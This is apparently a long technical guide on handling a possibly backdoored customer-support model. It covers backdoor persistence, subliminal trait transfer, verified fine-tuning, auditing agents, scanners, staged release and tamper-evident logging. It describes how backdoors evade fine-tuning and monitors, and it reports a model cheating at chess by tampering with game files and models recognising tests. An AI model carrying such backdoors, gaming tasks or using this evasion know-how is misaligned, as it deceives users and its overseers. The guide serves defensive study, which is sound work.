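Tuning a suspect model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived and were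 most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Newer experiments use training closer to what the company plans. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its operator's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the new task and a clean model with the same tuning scored 91.68%, a difference too small to notice in ordinary work.

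*Malice in Agentland* includes a test under conditions more favourable to the defender, who tuned the model on data from the same source as the attacker's poisoned set, with every poisoned example removed. The backdoor persisted. Zhang and colleagues found that longer tuning could worsen the data leak caused by their attack, because the model learned the private questions better. The attack also worked when the victim used LoRA.

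Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one in image-recognition models that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model for their own task. The attacker has to guess the kind of task but does not tamper with the victim's data or training. The downloaded model could therefore pass a sound test, and the result would still be little evidence that the tuned model is safe.

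Some training weakens backdoors, as the fall to 40% in *MetaBackdoor* shows. More targeted methods can do better, usually by working out the trigger first. *Poison-then-Hide* describes one such method, MARTINI, which reconstructs inputs that set off the backdoor and retrains the model to answer them correctly. This kind of repair depends on finding the right trigger, but a language model has far more possible triggers than anyone can search.

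Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves and have more reason to publish one that survives fine-tuning, so the evidence is biased and does not show how often an ordinary attacker's backdoor would last. It is still strong enough to show that fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, particularly when it trains an adapter, which leaves every original weight unchanged.

### Training other models on a suspect model's outputs

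After a few months of service, the company will have millions of replies from its support model. It may want to use them to train a smaller, cheaper model, or a trusted replacement for the suspect model that writes in the same style. Developers call this distillation. A teacher model produces the examples, and a student model learns from them. Experiments on subliminal learning show that reading the replies first and removing the bad ones may not be a sufficient precaution.

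Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it 50 different questions about its favourite animal, collecting 100 answers to each.

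In the test with wolves, the untrained student mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the teacher's numbers, it mentioned them in 22.0% with a rank-16 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect nearly vanished when the questions came without the standard opening instruction the student had seen in training, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

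That conclusion now looks too broad. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters. They also tested whether teacher and student have to be copies of the same model, and counted a run as a success only if the student beat every control student. Runs between identical Pythia models succeeded 97% of the time, with a median gain among the successes of 35.3 percentage points. Runs between Pythia and OLMo, a different model family, succeeded 14% of the time, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent between models with the same origin, but possible across models when the questions cover many subjects.

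In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves can pass the same way. They trained a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student acquired part of the backdoor, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

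In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students of teachers without this tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the increase.

Both of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text. The company would normally store only the text, which probably weakens the transfer but may not prevent it. In the same study, a student trained only on a teacher's written answers to unrelated questions, with every answer about spelling or counting filtered out, improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

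The company's most natural plan is also the riskiest. It would probably use LoRA to train the original developer's clean release on the suspect model's replies, and the suspect model appears to be a tuned version of that same base. The company should instead train the replacement on replies that its staff wrote, and label every stored reply with the model that produced it so that nobody later mistakes one for a human answer. If it has to use the suspect model's replies, choosing a replacement from another model family lowers the risk, but that replacement would still need the same inspection as a suspect model.

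### Checking that a job ran as agreed

If the company paid a provider to tune a model instead of running the job itself, it would want evidence that the provider used the right base model, data and settings. The simplest check is to repeat the whole job and compare the results, but that doubles the cost and requires access to the weights, which many providers keep secret.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a system called AFTUNE that repeats only parts of the job. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. In the standard configuration, a block is four layers by eight steps. At the edges between blocks, the provider saves the boundary states:

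- the activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) and the gradients, which pass back through the layers and show how to change the weights;
- the weights and the optimizer's running averages, at the start and end of each group of steps.

During training, the provider sends the client a hash of each saved state, so the provider cannot change the record afterwards. When training is over, the client picks some blocks of the run to check. An enclave on the provider's premises loads the saved state at the start of each block, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved state at the end. The weights never leave the enclave. Each block ends where the next begins, so the separate checks combine into a check of the whole run.

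If the provider has tampered with a share ρ of the blocks and the client checks m of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)^m

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, ten random checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one block is bad, the chance is 1%. Random checks therefore work well against a provider that skips much of the training to save money, but poorly against a brief, precise change. To detect poisoned data, Jin and colleagues recommend checking the first block of layers throughout the run, which shows whether the model received the agreed examples.

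| Measurement for a 14-billion-parameter model | Without AFTUNE | With AFTUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 114.1 s | 135.6 s |
| LoRA on 2,048 examples | 79.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Saved states, full fine-tuning | None | 213.5 GB |
| Saved states, LoRA | None | 158.6 GB |
| One answer | 359 ms | 387 ms |

In the full fine-tuning test, preparing a block took up to 20 seconds and checking it took 58 seconds. These delays are modest compared with running everything in an ordinary processor's enclave, which slowed a small image model by a factor of about 31.

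Storage is the larger burden. At the LoRA rate, three passes over 20,000 tickets would produce about 4.6 terabytes of saved states, and the company's larger model would probably need more. Because the states derive from the tickets, the provider has to guard them as carefully as the tickets and delete them after the audit. The provider can save only the hashes instead, but then it has to repeat the whole run if the client asks for a check.

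AFTUNE can also check individual answers from a model in use. These checks need at least 32-bit precision, because at 16 bits the rounding differences between machines are large enough to hide deliberate tampering. At 32 bits per weight, the company's model would take up 128 GB instead of 64 GB.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for an enclave. It lets a client verify that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) reports that proving one LoRA step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds and that a client can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. At that rate, the company's 3,750 steps would take roughly 17 to 33 hours to prove.

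Those figures are hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' account of an earlier system, which needed up to 15 minutes to prove one token of output from a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper by Akgül and colleagues also discusses unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. A client should wait for an independent test before relying on it.

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, prove something narrower and cheaper. Their system ignores how the provider trained the model and checks only how far the weights moved. The client sets a policy for the difference between the tuned and base weights:

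Δ = W′ − W

The policy can limit the size of Δ, its rank, or its number of nonzero entries. A client that ordered a rank-4 adapter could thus detect that the provider had secretly made a rank-20 change. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 3.8 MB proof took 8.2 minutes to produce and 310 milliseconds to check.

The rank test suits LoRA well. The size test looks weaker than Shang and Chen claim. They say it reliably rejects a change 10% over the limit, but at the confidence they quote, its alarm threshold is more than six times the limit. A rank-one change slightly over the limit would almost always pass.

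They state that their proofs do not certify behaviour, but suggest that backdoors tend to need larger or higher-rank changes than honest tuning, which would make a strict policy a partial defence. The French-speaking teacher in *Beyond Owls* is a counterexample. Dubiński and colleagues gave it its backdoor with a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers alone, so a policy that allowed the company's rank-16 adapter would have allowed that one too.

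An audit of the calculation has the same limit. AFTUNE takes the hash of the base model as its trusted starting point, so a backdoor already in the base passes every check, as do poisoned tickets supplied by the client. If someone with access to the archive had inserted 750 hostile conversations before the company hashed it, the provider could train on exactly the agreed data for exactly 3,750 steps, and every block the company checked would pass.

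## Inspecting the tuned model and deciding on its release

The tuned model is the original developer's release modified by the unknown uploader's tuning and the company's adapter. Either change could have introduced a backdoor, but the company can inspect only the adapter's training data.

Inspectors work in quarantine without a network connection. They use the developer's release and the uploader's version, running the latter both with the adapter on and with it off. They can compare the models' answers, analyse the difference between the models' weights, or have an auditing agent (another AI model with tools) investigate both the data and the answers.

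| Inspection | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour | Both models and a set of test prompts | Behaviour that appears only on other prompts |
| Analysing the weight difference | Both sets of weights, plus ordinary traffic if it runs during service | The purpose of a change, and anything already in the reference model |
| Auditing agent | Both models and the tuning data | Attacks that leave little trace in the data, and anything already in the reference model |

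### Comparing behaviour

Staff send the same prompts to each model under the same settings and look for differences they cannot explain. For the support model, they use 2,000 tickets that arrived after training. They check for wrong facts, unexpected links, sudden changes of language, and tool requests from a model that has no tools. They also add likely triggers, such as dates and product names.

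If all 2,000 answers are good, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence, where n is the number of tests. For 2,000 tests the limit is 0.15%, or about 75 bad answers a day at 50,000 requests. Even this limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. A trigger that consists of two common terms would be very hard to find by trial. With 10,000 candidate terms there are about 50 million pairs, and testing one pair a second would take 19 months.

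A program can also compare the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. The usual measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = (1/T) Σ D(p_t ‖ q_t)

Here p_t and q_t are the two models' probabilities at position t, and T is the number of positions. D is zero if the probabilities are identical.

A model with a low K can still have a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a backdoored model whose K averaged 0.000015 on eight reference prompts, and whose most likely next token matched the original's at every position. Two harmless versions of GPT-2, tuned on the same text with different random seeds, differed by 0.057, nearly 3,800 times as much. The two comparisons used different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the backdoored model would clearly have stayed under any sensible limit on those eight prompts.

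Some backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples, so a tester can detect the backdoor by letting the model write freely and searching the output for repeated phrases. In one small test from the same work, a backdoored model produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 samples, but never its trigger. A second model, whose backdoor came from a direct edit to the weights, produced neither. Testers can run this check on any suspect model with few resources, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

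### Analysing the weight difference

Subtracting the developer's weights from the suspect model's gives a difference ΔW for each matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each u_i is a direction in which the change moves the layer's output, and σ_i is the strength of the change in that direction. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) propose that the strongest directions correspond to the behaviour a model learned in tuning. They monitor the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer while the model runs.

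The monitor measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction. It learns the normal range from ordinary conversations, then flags any request that falls outside it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on nine backdoor set-ups and flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The workshop version of *Watch the Weights* reports that the method stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%.

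These results are impressive because the monitor had no examples of the trigger. However, the experiment tested only backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and the company is more worried about false answers and misused tools. Detection was also less consistent for models that had "unlearned" a topic, where the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about it.

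The false-positive rate has a simple upper limit. After n ordinary requests, the chance that the latest one sets a new minimum or maximum in any one direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the combined chance is at most about

2t/n

If the company's model has 64 layers, t is 2,560. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would then take 512,000 requests, or ten days of normal service. The limit is higher than it needs to be because one odd request often falls outside several ranges at once.

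The monitor widens its range after each flag, so a second use of the same trigger may pass. The company should let the range widen only after a person has cleared the flagged request. It should also set the initial range with old tickets rather than live requests, because a customer could use the trigger while the range is being set.

This kind of monitor can't clear a model before release, because it reacts only when a trigger arrives. At that point it can block the request, or remove the suspicious part of the activations and let the model continue. It also works reliably only when it can compare the model with the developer's release. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to a model's weights alone, results ranged from perfect to almost random.

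Before release, the same directions can help fill the gap in the intake record about the uploader's data. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed public OLMo, Qwen and Llama models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. They then found matching examples in OLMo's published training data. If the uploader's changes pointed to a subject unrelated to the model's advertised purpose, the company would have a reason to reject the model.

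A simpler scan looks for rows of a weight matrix that changed far more than the others. It flags any row whose change exceeds the average by more than 3 standard deviations (a z-score above 3). The backdoored model that looked almost identical in the behavioural comparison on eight prompts had a z-score of 226, so the scan flagged it.

But the scan also flags harmless tuning. For three models with the same base, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports maximum scores of 20.4 for a directly edited backdoor, 14.6 for one trained in with poisoned data, and 14.1 for a harmless adaptation. The company already knows that somebody tuned its model, so it would learn almost nothing new from such a flag.

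### Auditing agents

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 4, access to a tuning dataset and to the model before and after tuning. The agent could read individual examples, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to an attack it suspected, for instance by adding a possible trigger to every request. It then gave the tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

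The study covered eight attacks and five harmless tuning jobs. The attacks included a backdoor, two secret codes and a dataset with 1% hostile examples, and ordinary content filters did not detect them. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, making 260 audits per set and more than 1,400 in the whole study. The table shows how many of the attack audits the agent scored as dangerous at a threshold allowing 1% false positives.

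| Tools available to the agent | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Tuning data | 23.1% |
| Tuning data and questions | 20.3% |
| Tuning data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| The same, plus dataset summaries and Python | 56.2% |

The agent can use every tool in the table on the company's own adapter, but only those in the top two rows on the uploader's changes, because it has no data to read for those changes. Egler and colleagues also assume that the model was harmless before tuning, which the company can assume only about the developer's release.

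The 56.2% detection rate depends on very few harmless cases. Each set of tools had only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. With no false positives allowed, the same tools detected only 6.2% of attacks. Some false alarms were also partly justified. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful.

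Combining several audits catches more attacks than relying on one. Egler and colleagues had a further agent read ten finished audits and then do its own investigation. When the agents could only inspect the data and question the model, this approach detected 49.4% of attacks without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. One audit with those tools cost about $1, so the company can easily afford the combined approach.

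Reading the entire dataset matters too. If someone had inserted 750 hostile conversations among the 20,000 tickets, an agent that read 20 at random would have a 47% chance of missing them all. Summaries of the full dataset helped the agent find the attack in which 1% of the examples were hostile. The hardest attack to detect was subliminal learning from number sequences.

A hosted auditing agent would send the tickets to another company. Running an open-weight model in quarantine avoids this, but in the study Qwen 2.5 72B was worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at drawing out attacks. Newer open models may have closed some of the gap. Hostile data could include text that misleads either kind of model, so a low risk score alone should not be enough to approve a release.

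### What a clean result can establish

Neural Sentinel, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, looks for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. It inserts rare and special tokens into sample conversations and searches the model's replies for requests to run programs or to download or open files. It never carries out these requests. Each scan ends with one of three labels. Most scans took between seven seconds and two and a half minutes.

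| True condition | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner did not label any of the 17 clean models as backdoored, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a false-positive rate of p would clear all 17 with probability (1 − p)^17. This probability is 5% when p is about 16%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be that high. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false positives. Likewise, finding four of five backdoors is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%. The real rates may be worse still, because the scanner's rules were refined on the same models.

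The scanner labeled every clean model "suspicious", so it cannot clear a model. In this test, the label meant only that the scanner had failed to find a harmful request, partly because rare tokens produce unusual activity in clean models too. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if its output also contains harmful actions, so a model with a backdoor that told customers their warranties had expired would be labeled "suspicious", just like a clean model.

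Suppose that the company puts the chance of a backdoor in the uploaded weights at 5% before the scan. This number is a guess, because nobody has a reliable rate for public models. If the scanner detects a share d of backdoors and wrongly flags a share f of clean models, a prior probability π becomes

P(backdoor | no detection) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

P(backdoor | detection) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

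| Assumed accuracy | Before | After "suspicious" | After "backdoored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured (d = 80%, f = 0) | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| Pessimistic (d = 34%, f = 16%) | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The company should plan with the pessimistic 4%, since a real attacker may use a kind of backdoor that the scanner misses. It should treat an auditing agent's results on the tickets the same way. If the company starts with a 1% chance that someone poisoned the tickets, an audit with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate lowers that chance to 0.4% if it finds nothing and raises it to 36% if it finds something. An alarm would still more likely be false than true, but staff should hold the release, because they can usually check the alarm by reading the tickets the agent cites.

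Training the same adapter on the developer's release and comparing the two models' answers would reduce the uncertainty more than any of these scans. The training takes another ten hours. If the uploader's version is not clearly better at customer support, the company should discard it.

### Three release gates

If the uploader's version is worth keeping, the company gives it more access in stages. A 4% chance of a backdoor may be acceptable when the model writes drafts to a disk, but not when it can send money. Staff set the pass marks before they run the tests so that nobody lowers them after a disappointing result.

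| | Offline batch use | Text answers to staff | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Drafts for old tickets, without a network | Draft replies that staff check before sending | Order lookups and refunds of up to $50 |
| Checks before entry | All hashes match; weight scan, behavioural comparison and data audit are complete | Staff have read 2,000 offline drafts and found no unexplained error | 3,000 conversations with imitation tools produced no unrequested action; the refund limit holds when testers try to exceed it |
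| Who signs | Security lead | Security lead and support manager | Both, plus the head of finance |
| What sends it back | A changed file, or a harmful answer that staff can reproduce | A repeated false claim, a customer's private details, or an unexplained link | Any unrequested tool call, or a refund on the wrong order |

The engineer who tuned the model prepares the evidence but does not sign the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates these roles on a larger scale. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the smaller company, any one signer can refuse the release, and a director can review the decisions every few months.

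Letting the model answer customers directly, instead of drafting replies for staff, removes the person who checks each answer, even though it gives the model no new tools. The company should start with a small share of simple requests and require the same two signatures before increasing that share. If staff are still correcting many drafts, the model is not ready to answer customers directly.

For the tools gate, the head of finance needs a figure for the possible loss. Even after 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At 50,000 requests a day, that could mean 50 wrong refunds a day, totalling $2,500. A separate limit of $500 a day on automatic refunds would reduce the possible loss by four fifths.

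The control plane keeps the release record, which lists:

- the hashes of the base weights, adapter, template and settings, and the versions of the serving software;
- the test prompts, pass marks and every result, including failed runs;
- unresolved questions, such as the uploader's missing data;
- the permitted access, the names of those who signed, and the date on which approval ends.

Approval applies only to that exact combination. In the Neural Sentinel tests, the one backdoored model the scanner missed came in a different file format, and rounding the weights changed whether some triggers worked. The format may not explain the miss, but the company should test the files and serving software it will use. If it later makes a 4-bit copy to save memory, it should restart the checks on that copy at the offline gate.

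The remedy depends on the source of the failure. If staff find hostile conversations in the tickets, they remove them and train a new adapter from the untouched base model. If the uploader's version misbehaves with the adapter switched off, the company rejects it. Training the model until the bad answer disappears would be a mistake, because the backdoor may remain.

### How OpenAI widens access

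OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and monitors behaviour closely. It then adds protection against misuse at scale for public release.

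The order resembles the support company's gates, but internal access at OpenAI is much broader. Employees can let a model use more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at that point. A public chatbot without tools could do less damage than a model inside the company, so the support company defines its gates by what the model can reach as well as by who uses it.

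Limited use can also reveal faults that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use, which the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and later restored limited access (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). A release review that can send a model back is more useful than one that can only delay its release.

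OpenAI also wants stronger evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The long-term aim is a safety case like those used in aviation, which uses evidence to argue in an organised way that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI concedes that making one as rigorous for AI is difficult.

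The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test and setting thresholds that block a run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment, but the concern also applies to release tests. If a model can tell that a test ticket is artificial, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will treat customers. The company should use real tickets with invented personal details and give its imitation tools the same names and layout as the real ones.

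On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The useful part of this arrangement for a small company is an inspector whose job does not depend on the release. The company could get some of that independence by paying an outside tester for a few days before the tools gate.

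### Admitting adapters to a running server

Some serving software can load an adapter without restarting, which is convenient for an operator with many adapters but can bypass the release gate. A server could start with an approved model and later answer requests with an adapter that nobody inspected. If someone then unloaded the adapter, inspecting the server's current model would not reveal that the adapter had been used.

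vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, blocks this kind of loading by default. Red Hat, whose business includes software for running such servers, warns that operators sometimes copy a development setting that permits it into live systems. Anyone who can reach the server's interface may then be able to change the model. Red Hat recommends leaving the feature off, loading approved adapters at start-up, and keeping them in a private store under their hashes. It also advises an automatic check that refuses to start a server with the wrong setting. The company can do all of this without buying Red Hat's products.

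Before each start, the control plane checks the adapter's signature and hash against the release record. It also confirms that the base weights and scaling setting α are the ones staff tested. A good customer support score doesn't show that an adapter is secure, so the release tests for each new adapter should include prompts that ought to produce no tool call and others that contain invented confidential data. Staff can then search tool requests for that data to see whether the model tried to send it anywhere.

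Restarting causes little disruption, because loading the weights takes about two minutes and a second server can handle requests in the meantime. The control plane also compares the server's list of loaded adapters with the release record at regular intervals. If the list changes between restarts, staff take the server out of service and treat every answer since the last matching check as output from an unapproved model.

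## Recording what the model does in use

Someone may discover a wrong answer weeks after the model gave it. To find the other customers who received it, the company needs a record of every request. That record has to be reliable even if the model, the serving software or an employee is at fault. Before the first customer uses the model, the company therefore decides who writes the record and who can change it.

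### What the inference log contains

| Field | Who supplies it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | Gateway | Ordering events and noticing gaps |
| Customer, or the job that sent the request | Gateway | Finding everyone who received a bad answer |
| Hashes of the base model, adapter and chat template; version of the serving software | Control plane | Tying an answer to an approved release |
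| Settings, including temperature and random seed | Gateway | Repeating the request |
| Full input and output | Gateway | Searching for a trigger and correcting wrong answers |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Agent framework and the tool | Establishing what changed outside the model |
| Approvals and monitor decisions | The system that made each decision | Checking whether the safeguards worked |

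Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices. The gateway picks a new seed for each request so that hostile code on the serving machine can't choose a convenient one. The hashes come from the control plane, which checked the files before it started the server.

The full input is longer than the customer's message, because the chat template adds text and the company may add product pages. A log of customers' messages alone would have missed the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues studied. The company therefore has the gateway apply the template, and logs both the original message and the token numbers that go to the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging each document's identifier, source and hash,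 so that an investigator can tell whether someone changed a page. It also recommends keeping the raw text, because cleaning it up can remove invisible characters that an attacker put there.

Tool calls need more detailed records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separately records the action the model proposed, the command that ran and its effect. If the support model proposes an $80 refund and the tool refuses it, someone reading a log of proposed actions alone would think the company had lost $80. The recorder also stores policy checks, human approvals, sources, code versions and any delegation between agents. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so recording 50,000 events a day would add about 2.4 seconds and 26 MB.

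Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning text, partly because some providers forbid customers to log it. The company runs its own copy and is under no such restriction. It should keep any reasoning with the rest of the output, because an odd remark there may be the first sign of a trigger.

### What the host can add

The inference log covers requests and replies. The host's record covers programs that start, files they write and network connections they open.

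| Event | In the inference log | In the host's record |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly tells a customer that a warranty has expired | The full answer | Nothing unusual |
| A program hidden in the model's files reads passwords as the server starts | Nothing, because no request was involved | The program and the files it opened |
| Someone loads an unapproved adapter | The approved hash from start-up, now out of date | A new file that the server opened |
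| A tool program does more than the framework reports | The framework's account | Every process that ran |

The company makes the host's record at two levels, inside the virtual machine and on the physical host. Inside the virtual machine, the Linux kernel can report what the serving container does. These reports leave through a virtual serial port, so the machine needs no extra network connection. Hostile code that gains administrator rights inside the machine could stop or falsify the reports. The physical host therefore makes its own record of network traffic and disk writes, which such code can't alter without escaping the virtual machine. This second record doesn't show which program was responsible for the activity.

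A serving machine normally starts the same few programs and opens no connections, so its host record is short. An agent that runs tools produces a much longer record.

### Why the agent framework should not be the only writer

An agent framework usually writes the log of its own runs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, lost information even when nobody interfered. If a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a related reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs were missing tool calls.

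Careful reading does not make up for this. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to find the altered records. The model best at telling altered records from originals caught 49% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Three people read each record and, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

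A second record worked far better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the framework that recorded calls to the model and actions on its surroundings, the two points a run cannot avoid. A program compared the ledger with the framework's record in both directions. It flagged 64 of 66 alterations and none of the 84 unaltered records. With only 84 unaltered records, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3.5%, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The result is still strong evidence for keeping a separate record, because the researchers fixed the rules before the records existed.

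The company's gateway covers the first of these points, and the payment system's own list of refunds covers the second. If a refund on that list has no matching tool call, somebody bypassed the gateway. If the framework reports a refund that isn't on the list, either the request failed or the report is false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented case to show how much the choice of records matters. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in a chat window, but the authorization server, which issues permissions, has no approval for it, and this is enough to disprove the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log while moving data, so nobody can tell whether anyone approved it.

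Before the support company claims that a person approves every refund above $50, it should write down which version of the rule and what period the claim covers, and which records would show whether it is true. The approval records should come from a system that the model and its framework cannot write to.

The gateway sends its entries to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The staff who run the model have no account there, and the staff who run the storage cannot start or configure the model. This protects the company from a single dishonest employee. The log is less convincing to a customer in a dispute because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people who rely on such a log still have to trust its operator.

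### How a hash chain exposes a deleted entry

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes one for AI agents, each entry has a sequence number n, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ n_i ‖ e_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, e is the entry's content and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Shortened to four characters, part of the company's chain might look like this:

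| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Question about a delivery | 7c1e | a93f |
| 102 | Refund of $50 | a93f | 04d2 |
| 103 | Question about a warranty | 04d2 | e8b6 |
| 104 | Complaint | e8b6 | 51c0 |

Suppose that an employee deletes entry 102 to hide the refund.

1. A checking program starts at the beginning and recomputes each hash. Entry 101 is correct.
2. The next entry is now 103. Its previous hash is 04d2, but entry 101 has the hash a93f. The program reports a break, and the missing number 102 confirms it.
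3. The employee could renumber entry 103 and give it the previous hash a93f. That changes its own hash, so it no longer matches the e8b6 in entry 104.
4. Repairing entry 104 breaks entry 105, so the employee has to recompute everything up to the newest entry. A computer can do this for a day's 50,000 entries in about a second.
5. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash differs from any copy that left the building before the change.

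The outside copy is therefore essential. It should include the number of entries as well as the last hash, because a chain that somebody has cut short is still valid (*BioFirewall*, 2026). The company sends both to its auditor once a minute, so an employee could change at most the last minute's entries (about 35) unnoticed.

A secret key adds further protection because nobody can recompute the hashes without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tried five kinds of tampering on chains of this type, including deletion of a middle entry, and detected all 500 attempts. The logs had only ten entries each, and no test removed the last one, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

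Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish hashes on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. This could help two organisations that share no trusted third party. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Most of these techniques predate AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps and to Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates.

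A hash chain cannot show that an entry was never written, or that an entry was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a framework omit or invent a message in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed the check every time.

### How much to store

The daily volume is the number of tokens multiplied by the bytes kept for each. At 75 million tokens a day, the company's choices are:

| Detail | Bytes per token | Per day | Over 90 days |
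|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 4 | 0.3 GB | 27 GB |
| The 20 likeliest alternatives at each position | 160 | 12 GB | 1.1 TB |
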